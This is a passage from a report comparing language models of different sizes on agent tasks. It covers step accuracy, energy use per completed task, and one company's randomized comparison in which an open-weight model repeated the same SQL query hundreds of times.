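| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% | 30 J | 93.0% | 34 J |
| Ministral 3 3B | 98.8% | 51 J | 95.1% | 50 J |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.8% | 91 J | 94.8% | 73 J |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.7% | 124 J | 97.0% | 75 J |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.95% | 236 J | 98.8% | 199 J |

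Within the Qwen3, Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, step accuracy on both tasks rose with each increase in model size, except that Qwen3 8B and 14B tied on the order total. The pattern was less regular across families. For example, Ministral 3 3B did about as well as Qwen3 8B on tool calls.

Which model used the least energy per completed task depended on the task's length. For order totals, Llama 3.2 3B used the least from three steps to about 100, and Qwen3 8B used the least after that. For the harder tool calls, larger models took the lead at much shorter lengths. Qwen3 1.7B used the least energy up to about 20 steps, followed by Ministral 3 3B and then 8B, and the 27B model used the least beyond about 50 to 60 steps.

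Using a model that was too large or too small for the task could waste energy. On order totals of 20 steps, the 27B model used more than ten times as much energy per success as Llama 3.2 3B. At 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used almost four times as much energy per success as Qwen3 8B.

In 72 of 88 cases, the formula predicted a break-even point within the margin of error of the observed one. That is encouraging, but Siraj and Barbati made the predictions from the same runs they used to check them. The tasks were also synthetic, and the 27B model must have been heavily compressed to fit on a 16 GB graphics card, which may have lowered its accuracy.

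### One company's comparison of two models

Comparisons from everyday use are rarer. In *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026), the software company Funnel describes a test in which its internal data agent randomly assigned each new task to the open-weight GLM-5.2 or the closed Claude Opus 4.8. GLM took 7.8 seconds per model call and Opus took 18.1, but GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11 and took 14% longer overall.

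GLM kept sending the same query to try to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows. It sent one query 113 times in one run and a different query 254 times in another. Every call worked, so GLM got no error message to prompt it to stop. Catovic blames the harness as much as the model, because the tool's description was unclear, the harness didn't limit repeated calls, and some saved instructions mentioned tables that didn't exist. Opus worked around most of these problems.

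Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than those in most company accounts, but it provides little evidence about the effect of size, because Opus's size is undisclosed. Funnel's account gives neither success rates nor the number of tasks. Funnel went on to use GLM-5.3 even though Opus used tools more efficiently.

### Why usage is a poor measure of ability

People choose models for many reasons besides planning ability. A company may accept a weaker model because it is cheaper, answers faster, or can run on the company's own computers, which keeps customer data there. Siraj and Barbati rule out any model that cannot legally process the data before they compare accuracy. Memory can also determine the choice. Jain wanted a model that could run on a laptop alongside a browser and a code editor, and a larger one might have left too little memory for a long session.

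Large models also have advantages unrelated to ability. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* points out that they get more publicity and that the industry has already invested heavily in central services to run them. Customers of these services can use a large model without maintaining any hardware.

Counting calls or tokens can also be misleading about which model does the important work. In Gu and Lin's coding test, the 2B helper made 106 calls per task and Sol made 48, so the helper would look more popular, although it couldn't solve any of the tasks it tried alone. GLM's 254 identical queries would also count as heavy use. A hosting service's figures undercount models that people run on their own machines, because those calls never reach the service. This probably hides a larger share of the use of small models than of large ones.
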